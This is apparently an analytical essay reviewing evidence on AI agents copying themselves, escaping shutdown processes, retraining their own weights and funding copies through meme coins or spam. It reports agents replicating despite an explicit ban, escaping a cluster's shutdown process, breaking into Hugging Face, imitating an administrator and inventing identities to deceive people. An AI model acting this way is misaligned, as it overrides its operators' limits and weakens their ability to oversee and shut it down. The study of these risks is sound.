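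Guan and colleagues argue that earlier tests underestimated small models. They think these models reason well enough to do this kind of work and mainly lack specialised knowledge, which a good harness can supply as needed. They built an elaborate harness to do this and have withheld its details. If they are right, the ability to replicate depends on both the model and the harness, and a model that fails in a plain harness may succeed in a better one. In that case, the result is better evidence of what a skilled attacker could build than of what an ordinary office agent might do. The researchers had already written the harness, so none of the 15 runs required the model to think of writing one itself.

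The network was also easy for a worm to spread through. Every machine had a known kind of weakness, and the paper describes no defenders trying to remove the copies during the week. But the team deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding and did not tell it to try, so a criminal's version could be harder to spot. These omissions bias the result in opposite directions, and the size of each effect is unknown.

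### Household devices

Data-centre chips are scarce, so a replicator that could run on ordinary consumer electronics could spread to far more machines. Zhou and Freeman examined this possibility in a study that Anthropic published on 12 October 2026. Using a cluster of 15 television boxes, they showed that cheap hardware can run a fairly capable model, though extremely slowly. They separately tested whether models could carry out the spreading.

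They set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and planted a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the others, copy itself to them and get an AI model running on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of its five trials, Nolan reports. With so few trials, the same kind of confidence interval as before runs from 38 to 96 per cent. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman say that models stronger than GLM-5.2 can also complete the cycle.

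The tests left out some security steps, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), and the model directing the spread ran on a separate server. Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026) quotes the study as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

Anthropic's results seem to conflict with Palisade's. In May, a 27-billion-parameter model in Palisade's test broke into three machines in a row and installed itself on each, but in October Anthropic found that models of that size couldn't complete the cycle. The tasks probably explain the difference. Each of Palisade's agents had to produce one copy, on a data-centre server with powerful chips for which well-documented software exists. Anthropic's worm had to get models working several times over, on household devices that nobody designed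 to run them.

Such devices can run only models far less capable than replication requires. Saxton put a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on the small computer that controls some of his house, which has 4 gigabytes of memory. He gave the model three rules and a list of three devices. It followed the rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One evening with one model isn't a study, but each of Anthropic's television boxes also had 4 gigabytes of memory, so the test gives some idea of what can run in that much memory. A model able to plan a break-in has to be spread over many boxes.

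Zhou and Freeman found that copies can get better from one generation to the next, which has had less attention than the television boxes but may matter more. They let small models leave notes for the copies that came after them. According to Nolan, the first generation got a model working 45 per cent of the time, and later generations up to 84 per cent. The copies inherited this advice without any change to their weights. An automaton could likewise pass on what it had learned in its child's prompt.

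The other success rates all come from agents that started without any experience, so they may understate what later generations could do. Suppose each copy gets two chances to set up another, and this job is the only hurdle. At a success rate of 45 per cent, R is 0.9 and the population shrinks. At 84 per cent, R is nearly 1.7 and the population grows. A family of agents could therefore look harmless in a test of its first generation and become self-sustaining a few generations later, if it survived that long and its notes were correct. Wrong notes would spread to the descendants just as readily.

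### What would settle the question

Experiments have shown that an AI agent can break into a machine and create a working copy of itself that then repeats the process. Qwen3.6-27B did this across four rented machines. It is still unknown whether any agent can keep doing so in an environment that nobody has prepared for it.

No experiment described here let agents search the real internet for machines, because that would be illegal and dangerous. None tested them against a company's ordinary defences or against people trying to remove the copies. Palisade stopped its chain after three hops, and the Toronto worm ran for a week without interference. So there is hardly any evidence on persistence, which was also among the agents' weakest areas in RepliBench. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports Anthropic's advice to make devices harder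 to infect but also to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay". That advice may be prudent, but it rests on reasoning about how hard the copies would be to remove, since nobody in the experiment tried to remove any.

These experiments leave two other routes untested from start to finish. In the first, a hosted model steals its own weights and runs them elsewhere. In the second, which Wen has in mind, an agent rents a machine with money it has earned and installs a copy there, without needing to break in. RepliBench covers some of the skills involved, but scores them separately.

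A much more informative test would still take place on an isolated network. A separate team would build the network with the mixture of well-kept and neglected machines found in a real organisation, and would switch on the usual monitoring. The researchers would not give the agent any machine's address, and they would not restart a chain of copies that had died out. Each copy, including the model that makes its decisions, would have to run on hardware the copies had found. Defenders would remove whatever they noticed. The researchers would report R over many generations, measured across repeated runs and including the failures. If R stayed above 1 while the defenders worked as they normally would, the test would show that an agent can sustain itself by copying, and it would be very hard to argue that the experiment had been designed to succeed.

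A negative result would be harder to trust. R might stay well below 1 because the harness was poor or the model held back. The result would be most informative if the agents died out even though the team had used the strongest models available, removed their tendency to refuse and let the copies pass on notes. Even then, it would apply only to that generation of models, and next year's might do better.

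The claim about household devices is easier to check because Zhou and Freeman gave it a date, the end of 2026. Anyone with access to their test can run the best model under 30 billion parameters in January 2027 and see whether it reaches all eight devices. For the headline claim to be true, the model directing the spread would also have to run on the devices.

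## Do agents copy themselves without being told to?

Experiments that tell an agent to copy itself show only whether it can. Most experiments have pushed the agent towards copying to some degree, so the evidence on whether agents would copy themselves unasked depends heavily on the instructions they were given.

### How hard the instructions push

In both Fudan's first experiment and Palisade's, researchers directly ordered agents to copy themselves, which is the strongest form of prompting. Only the refusals are therefore evidence of whether agents are inclined to copy themselves.

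Telling an agent to survive is a weaker instruction than telling it to copy itself. The prompts in Fudan's follow-up included "prevent yourself from being killed", according to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026). The agents came up with copying as a method, but the researchers had given them the goal of surviving. Wired describes models that choose to copy themselves after "a little bit of prompting", which seems too mild a description of that instruction.

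An ordinary job under pressure gives the agent an even weaker push to copy itself. Nobody mentions copying or survival, but extra copies would help. In the weakest case, the agent has the access it would need to copy itself, but nothing prompts it to and copying would not help with its task. Copying then would be the clearest sign that an agent is inclined to copy itself, but the replication experiments discussed so far did not test this case.

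### Two studies on a server cluster

The best evidence on agents doing ordinary jobs comes from two experiments by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, one for the July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* and one for the February 2026 edition. Both tested the same 18 models. Three of the models were tested with and without step-by-step reasoning, making 21 variants, and each variant had ten trials. Zhang and colleagues, from the same laboratory, describe both experiments in more detail.

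The 2025 experiment was the overloaded-service test, run on a cluster of servers. The researchers simulated a surge in demand by tripling the response time that the agent saw. They counted a replication whenever the agent launched at least one new copy of itself. To complete the task, the agent had to reach at least three running copies and confirm that the service had recovered. Running more than three copies counted as overuse.

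In the 2026 experiment, the agent had to keep the service available while an automated process kept shutting down the service's copies to free up resources. The cluster managed these copies as a group, and adding more helped only briefly because the process kept shrinking the group. The researchers counted any new copy as a replication, but the agent completed the task only if it set up a separate group that the process could not reach, which they call an "escape".

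| Model | Surge: copied itself | Surge: overuse | Shutdowns: copied itself | Shutdowns: escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 100% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 10% | 90% | 50% |
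| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% | 90% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 90% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 30% | 100% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 100% | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 40% |

In each experiment, 18 of the 21 variants copied themselves at least once. Only seven ever escaped. During the surge, Claude Sonnet 4 made exactly two new copies in every trial, as the task required, while Qwen2.5-72B averaged 6.6. GPT-4o exceeded two copies in only one of its ten trials, but that trial probably produced about 20, since the ten trials produced 38 in total.

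Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the agents show "a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication", which is true only if one overshoot in ten trials counts as pronounced. In the surge experiment, 14 variants overshot at least once, but only 7 did so in at least half of their trials. In the shutdown experiment, the counts were 11 and 8.

The 2025 edition also reports that the risk grows with model size within a family. In the Qwen2.5 series, the share of trials in which the model copied itself rose from 0 per cent for the smallest model to 40 and then 100 per cent for the larger ones. But a small model may fail to copy itself because it can't work out how. The edition's safety score doesn't account for this, since any model that never produces a copy gets a perfect score. Llama 3.3 70B got one in the surge experiment even though it never fixed the service.

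All of these models date from May 2025 or earlier. The 2026 edition tested newer ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for other risks but reports no replication results for them.

### A ban and a threat

The laboratory also ran the surge experiment with four variants under stricter instructions. In one version, the laboratory told the agent not to use or interfere with any of the cluster's resources. In another, it kept the ban and added that the agent would be shut down and replaced by another agent if it failed. The table shows how often each variant copied itself.

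| Model | No ban | Ban | Ban and threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 90% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 100% | 90% | 90% |

Under a ban on replication, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself but Claude Sonnet 4 continued in every trial, according to Zhang and colleagues' figures. They nevertheless write that the Claude models obeyed the ban perfectly, "ceasing all replication". Claude Sonnet 4 looks safe in their analysis because its overuse rate was zero.

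I find this more worrying than the overshooting, because Claude Sonnet 4 did something its instructions ruled out. But the instructions were contradictory, since the agent had to restore the service without using the resources this required. A good engineer would report the conflict and ask what to do.

The threat of shutdown made very little difference. With the threat, o4-mini copied itself in three trials out of ten instead of two, and its overuse rose from no trials to two. Both rises could easily be chance, though Zhang and colleagues see in o4-mini a "tendency to disregard constraints when self-preservation is at stake". The other three variants copied themselves as often with the threat as without it. Reliably detecting a rise from 20 to 30 per cent would take about 300 trials with the threat and 300 without.

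### A wish to survive or ordinary maintenance

A competent engineer would add copies to an overloaded service. Cluster operators often leave this to an autoscaler, a simple program that adjusts the number of copies to demand, and nobody takes its copying as evidence that it wants to survive. In the surge experiment, an agent could not complete the task without copying itself.

The 2025 edition nevertheless treats the decision to copy as "autonomous intent" and includes "intent activation" among its milestones. In the published logs, agents reach this milestone by looking up which group they belong to and how many copies are running. Llama 3.3 70B reached it in all ten surge trials but never made a copy. The milestone therefore shows that an agent looked up this information, which it would do whatever its motive.

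The agents also had some hints. The 2025 instructions referred them to a manual on operating the cluster, and in one log, o4-mini opened a ready-made file in its own folder whose name refers to scaling. Nobody told the agents to make copies, but the researchers had given them easy access to the means.

The shutdown experiment looks like a better test of survival, but the agent was the service it had to keep available, so protecting the service and protecting itself required the same actions. Its operator also gave it conflicting signals by asking for uninterrupted service while running a process that reclaimed the service's resources. An agent that escapes defeats that process, which would be serious in a real company, but it also follows its instructions.

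Zhang and colleagues argue that a threat can "unlock aggressive, high-risk replication strategies". They cite Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose overuse rate was 0 per cent in the surge experiment and 70 per cent in the shutdown experiment. But the rate was higher in the shutdown experiment for seven variants and lower for ten. The two rates also don't seem to measure the same thing. In the shutdown experiment, Qwen2.5-72B repeatedly tried to expand its group to nine copies, yet its overuse rate was zero. The comparison therefore can't show that a threat changes an agent's motives.

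The individual logs are more informative, and those published by Zhang and colleagues mostly seem to show agents doing maintenance badly. In one surge trial, Qwen3-8B picked the first group in an alphabetical list, which belonged to an unrelated service, and expanded it to five copies and then ten. An agent trying to preserve itself would have little reason to copy a different program. In a trial with shutdowns, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a new group, detected that the old one was still shrinking and created another. It seems to have misjudged when the job was finished.

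The researchers also recorded Qwen3-8B's written reasoning. After its first new copy failed to reduce the load, the model considered whether the copy was not ready yet or the readings were out of date, and decided to check before adding more. The passage is about the service and does not mention the agent's own future. Written reasoning can leave things out, so this is only modest evidence, but it supports the same conclusion as the agent's actions.

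The agent's behavior after the emergency would be more revealing, because an agent doing maintenance should remove the extra copies once demand falls, while one trying to persist would have a reason to keep them. The 2025 edition describes removing copies as part of the job, but the instructions defined the task as complete as soon as the service recovered, and the researchers did not score removal.

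Zhang and colleagues defend their simplified scenarios by comparing them to crash tests. The comparison is partly fair, because many individual developers do give agents full control of their own clusters, and it is useful to know which models overshoot. But a crash test doesn't measure how often drivers crash. Likewise, these experiments show what agents do when copying solves their problem, not how often they would copy themselves otherwise.

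### Agents that retrained their own model

In September 2026, the AI security company Irregular published a related finding in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*. Its researchers used the same open-weight model to run a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application was supposed to translate plain English into a made-up query language, but it initially got every test question wrong. The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect results and asked it to fix the problem.

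The agent traced the fault to the shared model, trained that model further and deployed the new version. This changed both the application and every later instance of the agent. The researchers had given the agent the weights, training tools and a way to install a new model, but had not asked it to use any of them.

Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had the tools and the weights, and less likely when there was an obvious fix in the application's code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, though they completed the whole update less reliably. Irregular also showed that a retrained model could learn sensitive information and repeat it later, and that retraining could remove a refusal the model had learned.

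This differs from replication because the number of agents stays the same while the model behind them changes. The agent Irregular studied did not set up another agent or move to a new machine.

The two behaviours are related because in both cases an agent decides what will be running after its task ends, using access that its operator gave it for another purpose. If an agent retrained its model and then copied itself, the copies would inherit any changes, such as the loss of a refusal to spread.

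Irregular's finding also makes it harder to read these results as evidence of a survival instinct. In *Compound Agents Agenda*, Gorbachev notes that most current threat models assume AI systems will tend to preserve and improve themselves, and asks what the "self" is, since it could be the weights or the agent as a whole. Irregular's agent overwrote its weights to fix a translation bug, which was self-improvement if the self is the whole agent, but meant overwriting itself if the self is the weights. A simpler explanation is that the agent was trying to finish its job and used whatever worked.

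The 2026 edition of the Shanghai report found a milder form of self-modification. Researchers left OpenClaw agents for 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and recorded how the agents changed the files that hold their core instructions. Agents running on weaker models changed little, while those running on MiniMax-M2.1 rewrote a lot. Agents whose original, human-written instructions told them to put security first mostly left the files alone.

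### Outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of an agent replicating itself outside a test without someone telling it to. This does not count commercial agents that start sub-agents as designed. In October, after Anthropic's study of household devices, *AI models are approaching the ability to replicate autonomously* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) still described fully independent replication as unproven.

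Zhang and colleagues mention one possible exception, in which a misconfigured agent kept increasing the number of running containers on a user's cluster indefinitely. They give no date, source or further details, and it is unclear whether the containers held copies of the agent or some other program. If the containers did hold copies, the incident would be the closest case to unprompted replication in ordinary use, though the misconfiguration suggests an error rather than an attempt to spread.

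Agents have done other things without being told to. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) counts three major incidents in which agents got out of their restricted environments and took unauthorised actions. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board to work together on their tasks, and imitated an administrator's username. In another, agents that the UK's AI Security Institute was evaluating invented human identities to deceive people.

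OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. METR's investigation that August found that about 700 agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how they were being scored in an evaluation. They didn't need to copy themselves to reach that number, because OpenAI was already running about 1,200 agents in the evaluation. *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) reports researchers' warning that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

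These cases show that agents will use unapproved methods when doing so helps with a task. Copying could well become one of those methods when an agent needs more computing power or has to keep a job running. Moody objects to calling such agents "rogue" because the word makes them sound human. The same objection applies to saying they have a will to survive, since an agent pursuing an ordinary goal could spread just as widely without one.

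Wen's automatons are set up to copy themselves from the start, because a person launches software designed to fund offspring. Evidence that agents rarely copy themselves unasked is therefore reassuring about accidents in ordinary use, but it has little bearing on cases where people want the copies.

### How to find out

A better experiment would test threats to the agent separately from threats to the service it looks after. In one version, the cluster would be about to shut down the agent, but another agent would be ready to take over and keep the service safe. In another, the service would be at risk and the agent would not. If agents often copied themselves in the first version, that would be good evidence of an inclination to survive. If they copied themselves only when the service was at risk, the better explanation would be that they were trying to maintain the service.

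A test of whether agents copy themselves without being told to should give the agent another solution that works as well as copying. The researchers would allow copying in some trials, forbid it in others and not mention it in the rest. They would also let demand rise and then fall to see whether the agent removed its copies, and compare the results with those of an ordinary autoscaler, which is software that adds and removes computing capacity as demand changes. Some agents should have an unrelated task and no reason to copy themselves.

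The result would apply only to the version of the model the researchers tested, because training can change a model's inclinations. The forum post *What Happens When a Model Thinks It Is AGI?* describes training models to claim to be AGI (AI with general abilities like a person's). This narrow training caused broad, unintended shifts in behaviour across a set of tests, some of which gave the model a chance to copy itself out of its developer's control. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the experiment after each significant round of training.

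Ten trials per model are also far too few to rule out rare behaviour. An agent that copied itself in a quarter of trials would still have about a 6 per cent chance of making no copies in ten. If an agent made no copies in 3,000 trials, its true rate would probably be below one in 1,000, but even that rate could produce many copies if millions of agents were running.

Records from ordinary use would help detect rare cases. Hosting companies and model providers could log each new agent and the person or rule that authorised it, then investigate any agent that had neither. A single well-documented case would show that unprompted replication happens. If the companies found no cases in a large and complete set of records, that would be much stronger evidence that agents seldom copy themselves unprompted than any laboratory result, at least for machines on which records are kept.

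## Can copies earn enough to keep running?

An agent that rents servers instead of breaking into them needs a way to pay for them. In Wen's plan, each automaton pays with what it earns from honest work and spends the surplus on child agents. Since late 2024, several projects have given agents a wallet or a budget and left them to earn money, which provides some evidence on whether this works.

### What a child costs

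Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, count an agent as self-funding when its expected income at least covers its operating costs:

expected income ≥ model use + tools + servers + payment fees + failed attempts

An agent pays for its model whether or not the work succeeds, so a job that takes three attempts costs about three times as much as one that succeeds on the first.

Breaking even keeps one agent running but leaves nothing for a child. The time an agent needs to save for one is

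days to save = cost of a child ÷ (daily income − daily running cost)

Here is an example with invented figures. An agent costs $5 a day to run. It spends $60 on each child, $10 to set it up and $50 to run it for its first ten days. Competitors ruin the agent's line of work after 90 days. Half of all children find work before their money runs out. R is again the average number of children that each agent sets up successfully, which here means that they go on to support themselves.

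| Daily income | Days to save for a child | Children in 90 days | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | Never | 0 | 0 |
| $5.50 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| $6.00 | 60 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $7.00 | 30 | 3 | 1.5 |

If each agent earns $6 a day, the population halves with each generation, and at $7 it grows by half. Small changes in prices therefore have a large effect on agents near the break-even point. Growth also tends to undo itself, because children that do the same work as their parents compete with them for customers, which lowers everyone's income.

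### Spore.fun

On 25 December 2024, Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, a company that rents out computing through a blockchain, launched Spore.fun, the first serious attempt to make agents pay for their own reproduction. Its credo was "AI must be created only by AI". For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the project for four months, collecting 17,214 posts by the original agent, tracing payments on the blockchain and interviewing the developers.

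Each agent first issued a meme coin, a digital token with no product or business behind it, which people buy for fun or because they hope the price will rise. The agent promoted its coin on X and paid for its computing out of the proceeds. Once the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent could reproduce. If the coin didn't reach that value within a set period, for example 14 days, the agent had to destroy itself, and any money left over went into a common fund. Each new agent received its parent's settings with a few random changes, such as how often to post.

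The $500,000 was a value on paper. Spore.fun multiplied the latest price by the number of tokens that could ever exist, so a coin with a billion tokens reached the target when somebody paid a twentieth of a cent for one. The agent might have received only a small fraction of that sum.

Phala ran the agents on sealed hardware, known as a trusted execution environment. The chip isolates a program and its memory from everything else on the machine, so even the machine's owner cannot read or alter them. An agent can create the key to its wallet inside the sealed area. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) explains that nobody, including the person who deployed the agent, can then take the key, inspect the agent's state or sign a payment in its place.

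This protected the agents' money and memory, but people still had a lot of influence over them. The developers kept a kill switch and rewrote the procedure for launching children. X could limit or suspend the agents' accounts. People could also affect the agents' memories from outside, because the agents stored the replies they received. For example, trolls repeated an insult until one agent began to echo it.

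#### Five generations

The original agent had two children, called Adam and Eve. The third generation had six members, the fourth had four, and the fifth had one. R, the average number of children per agent, was therefore 2, then 3, then about 0.7, then 0.25. By 18 May 2025, only the original agent was still running.

The main exploiters were "snipers", traders and bots that watched the public wallets used to fund new coins. As soon as a parent launched a child's coin, snipers bought up the early supply, which left little for ordinary buyers and drained the money the child needed. The developers then split the funds across seven possible launches and kept the one that snipers had affected least. Ordinary buyers complained, so the developers switched to a series of trial launches and announced a coin only once its early buyers looked genuine.

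Hu and Rong do not give a specific cause for each agent's end. Besides snipers, they mention a slump in meme coins. Under the rules, any agent whose coin failed to reach the target shut down. Tong planned for Adam's descendants to launch without protection from snipers, in the hope of a few spectacular successes. Eve's would accept proposals from people and set money aside for running costs, but neither family lasted until May.

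The survivor is the best evidence here that an agent can pay its own way. Its wallet held about $114,000. If the agent could turn that into cash, the money would last more than ten years at $30 a day, which is what a later experiment spent on one agent. But it had sold its buyers only a chance to resell at a higher price, and it came first, when the idea was new. Its descendants all failed, even though they had much the same software and the same way of making money.

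### The automatons' accounts

Wen wanted agents to earn money by selling useful things, and Conway Research made each automaton's use of models depend on its balance. As the balance falls, the automaton moves down through the survival tiers, first switching to a cheaper model and then hardly using a model at all. It stops running when the balance reaches zero.

The tiers make an automaton's savings last longer only if they cut its costs by more than its income. Suppose an automaton spends $5 a day and earns $4. If switching to a cheaper model cuts its costs to $2 and its income to $1, it still loses $1 a day, so its savings last no longer. This could easily happen, because the weaker model has to find the work that the stronger one couldn't.

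Little is known about how automatons have fared. The 18,000 registrations in the first days don't show how many agents are still running, let alone earning money. In his February interview, Wen said that thousands of automatons were checking for new versions of their software. According to TBPN Digest, he was loading server credit $1,000 at a time, the agents were using it up within minutes, and he had run his personal credit cards to their limits. Some agents may have been paying him back, but he was clearly financing the population at that stage.

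Wen was vague about which automatons made money. He explained that an agent with a profitable trading method would keep it secret, as a human trader would. That is a fair reason not to publish methods, but he could publish totals without revealing any method, such as how much outsiders had paid automatons and how many automatons had funded a child from their earnings. As of early December 2026, no such figures appear to be public, and there seems to be no documented case of an automaton that earned the money for a child.

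Individual accounts don't show whether agents can earn enough to keep running. In Fortune Cat's *Surviving as an AI Agent*, an agent on Conway Cloud says it has run for more than 230 hours and has about $7.61 of credit left. We can't tell from the balance whether the money came from customers or from the person who launched the agent.

A separate platform, build or die, gives each agent a deposit to cover its running costs. *The Graveyard* lists 66 of the platform's agents that have stopped. One ran for 950 cycles without a single customer. Another had five requests for its service, all free. Owners shut some down before their money ran out. The list suggests that many agents build something nobody wants, but it can't give a survival rate because it leaves out any agents that are doing well.

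### Thirty dollars a day

In *OpenLife*, a research project in Japan, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, starting in spring 2026. Each agent would stop running if its budget ran out. The researchers set no tasks, but they repaired failures and created the agents' accounts, because an agent cannot get an identity or a wallet by itself. The first income the researchers counted as self-earned was $5, on day 85.

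One of the six, sami, publishes its own accounts. samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* records a budget of $30 a day and one paid job, building a small bot for a client in the second week. The researchers, however, date the first earnings much later. They may not have counted the job as the agent's own work, or sami's record may be wrong, since it reconstructs its past from notes each time it starts up. Even if the $50 is right, it covered only about 2 per cent of the costs.

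Most of sami's attempts to earn money failed before it got any paid work. One writing platform banned its account and another suspended it. A marketplace for agents turned down all of its bids, and a second listed its services but brought no work. A more capable model might have written better bids, but it would still have needed an account on these platforms.

Some of the spending was also overhead. Early on, the software woke sami every five minutes, including at night. Each wake-up cost a few cents, and most of the daily budget went on wake-ups after which the agent just went back to sleep. The researchers fixed this by lengthening the interval. An agent without anyone to help it would have to find such waste itself and pay for the computation needed to do so.

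### The iLands emails

Around early August 2026, AI agents began emailing journalists to ask for paid work, and by September they were writing to academics too. The agents came from iLands, a platform where people create agents with names and personalities and give each one a budget of "tokens" (units of credit, not pieces of text). According to figures from iLands' founder, Kaixin Tang, reproduced in Smith (2026), a thousand tokens pay for about a dollar of computing, a new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, and the average agent used about 230 a day. At that rate, the starting budget lasts between 13 and 43 days.

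Tang counted more than 27,000 agents. Only 173 had used up their budgets and entered "Deep Rest", a pause from which they can recover. Many agents were probably still running on their starting budgets, and Tang said the company was covering much of the cost, so the low number is weak evidence that agents can earn enough to keep running. By 23 October, iLands had 77,508 active agents. No account of iLands cited here reports that its agents reproduce, so the growth came from people creating more of them.

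Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes more than a dozen messages from AI agents in three days, most of them offering research for around $25. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Jeff Sebo, who studies the ethics of AI at New York University, counted about 40 in a week. Other agents offered to describe surveillance footage or to explain, for a fee, what an AI agent is. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an agent called Yun, whose profile picture appeared to show a child. Yun called looking for work "a survival mechanic" and had gone 26 days without an order.

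Tang apologised to Sebo and said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. If so, many agents came up with the same tactic independently. They needed money, had email, and could send messages for almost nothing.

Agents can keep running despite poor results because their computing costs so little. An agent that uses 23 cents of computing a day can run for 109 days on one $25 job. If it sent ten emails a day (an invented figure), it would break even with one such job for every 1,090 messages. The other 1,089 recipients would each lose a little time, which doesn't appear in the agent's accounts. An agent can therefore cover its costs while doing more harm than good, which is a problem for the idea that earning money proves an agent useful. The automaton's second law forbids spam, but an automaton that obeys it gives up one of the cheapest ways to look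 for customers.

Even so, few iLands agents seem to have sold much. The company advertises its successes in *The User-Generated Agent Network*. One agent earned $25 for a history of a railway tunnel and another $25 for a bassline. A third won a $105 contract, a fourth licensed two songs for $100 and a fifth sold a game adventure for $20. These earnings total $275, which would pay to run all 77,508 agents for about 22 minutes if each still cost 23 cents a day. The agents have certainly earned more, since the page mentions other sales without prices, but a company with many self-supporting agents would presumably advertise that instead.

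Some of the success also came from novelty. The agent that iLands calls its earliest verified dollar earner had written to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who shared the letter. Another wrote to the philosopher Henry Shevlin and got a paid commission. A polite request for work from an AI attracted attention the first few times because it was unusual, but 77,000 agents can't support themselves by sending similar letters.

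In December, *Viral AI Agents Are Obsessed With Explaining How Bad They Are* (Koebler, 2026) reported that the agents were now mostly offering articles about their own failure to earn anything. One offered, for $600, the story of how it had worked for 78 days and made nothing. Another had received one order, from its owner. When Koebler asked the company about this, Tang restarted some users' agents that had run out of money. The company can therefore restart an iLands agent that runs out of money whenever it likes, although the agents' emails make running out sound final.

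### Why better models may not be enough

Qu and colleagues think self-funding agents could arrive soon, but list several obstacles. On a test made of real freelance projects, the best agents completed only 2.5 per cent to a professional standard. Small mistakes build up over long jobs, and an agent that changes its own methods may damage ones that used to work. Hardly any tests measure profit, so an agent can look successful while spending more on a task than a customer would pay.

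The 2.5 per cent comes from a 2025 study, and agents have become much more capable since then. Qu and colleagues also point out that an agent needs only one profitable niche to fund itself, and doesn't have to be good at everything or make money all the time. They mention an agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a model that costs around a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week, according to its maker, MiniMax. These are separate systems, so the figures don't prove that either made a profit, but they do make a profit plausible. On iLands, running an agent costs so little that a single $105 contract could keep one going for more than a year.

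Competition is a harder problem, and better models don't remove it. An automaton runs on a model that anyone can rent. Tangermann points out that his publication could use ChatGPT to generate the articles on offer for free if it wanted them. When a model improves, the automaton can do more, but its customers can also do more without it. To keep a margin, it has to add something the model doesn't provide, such as a reputation, unusual data or the initiative to spot work that nobody has asked for. Human businesses manage this with tools their competitors can also buy, so it may be possible for an automaton too. But when a successful automaton copies itself, it creates a competitor with the same skills.

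Agents may face less competition in dishonest work. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for steady income may drift towards spam or fraud because these pay better, and that safety training would reduce this risk but not remove it. The first population of agents to support itself could therefore do so by cheating people. That would refute the claim that agents can't earn enough to keep running, but it wouldn't support the manifesto's claim about honest work.

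Agents can last a long time without customers if people keep paying for them. The owners on iLands pay because they enjoy their agents, Wen paid because he believed in the project, and the OpenLife researchers paid because they wanted data. Sponsors can fund child agents too. A population that lives on donations can grow as long as the donors stay interested, but it doesn't have the independence Wen wants.

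### An honest set of books

A convincing test would need real customers, since a simulated market can't show whether anybody wants what the agents sell. Researchers could start a few hundred agents with equal budgets and, each time one saved enough to fund a copy, record the copy in a ledger instead of launching it. A person could then launch some of the recorded copies, with the prompt and the amount of money the parent had chosen, to find out how many support themselves. This would measure R without letting a population grow unsupervised.

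The accounts would have to separate strangers' payments from money supplied by owners, the platform or other agents. Public payment records help, but an owner can pose as a customer by paying from a second wallet, so an auditor would have to check a sample of the buyers. Income from issuing coins should be listed separately. Costs should include computing at its undiscounted price and the hours people spend creating accounts and fixing faults. The records should also include complaints and refunds, because otherwise a successful spammer would count as an honest business.

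Nobody could rescue an agent that ran out of money. The researchers would publish the list of agents before the start so they couldn't quietly drop the failures. They would run the test for at least a year, long enough for the novelty to wear off. If R for the honest agents stayed above 1 for several generations, Wen would be right about the economics. If it stayed below 1, the result would hold only for that year's models and prices. In the invented example, cutting an agent's running costs by a dollar a day would help it as much as earning an extra dollar a day.

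Wen could provide part of the answer now. Conway Research records which automaton created which, and the automatons' wallets are on a public blockchain. An auditor could start with every automaton that has a child and check who paid for it.

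## What many copies would do to oversight and shutdown

Whoever pays for an agent can stop it by no longer paying, but that would not work on copies that paid their own expenses or ran on stolen machines. Qu and colleagues call shutting down a single agent trivial, because the operator can end the program or withdraw the agent's credentials. Each of a thousand copies on other people's machines may be just as easy to switch off, but somebody has to know where it is and have the authority to act.

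### From one agent to many

A population of copies has no single off switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that even a system run by one company may be spread over many computers. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets a business halt one request, one agent or its whole account by blocking the credentials its agents need. This can stop any number of copies at once if they all depend on credentials the business controls, but a copy with its own weights on a stranger's computer may not need those credentials.

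Removing every copy also requires a complete list of them, and nobody has one. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain that identity schemes on the open internet cover only the agents whose operators choose to join. A list can also be misleadingly long. Moltbook, the social network for agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers found only about 17,000 people behind them. No one can monitor the whole internet the way an operator can monitor everything on a single platform.

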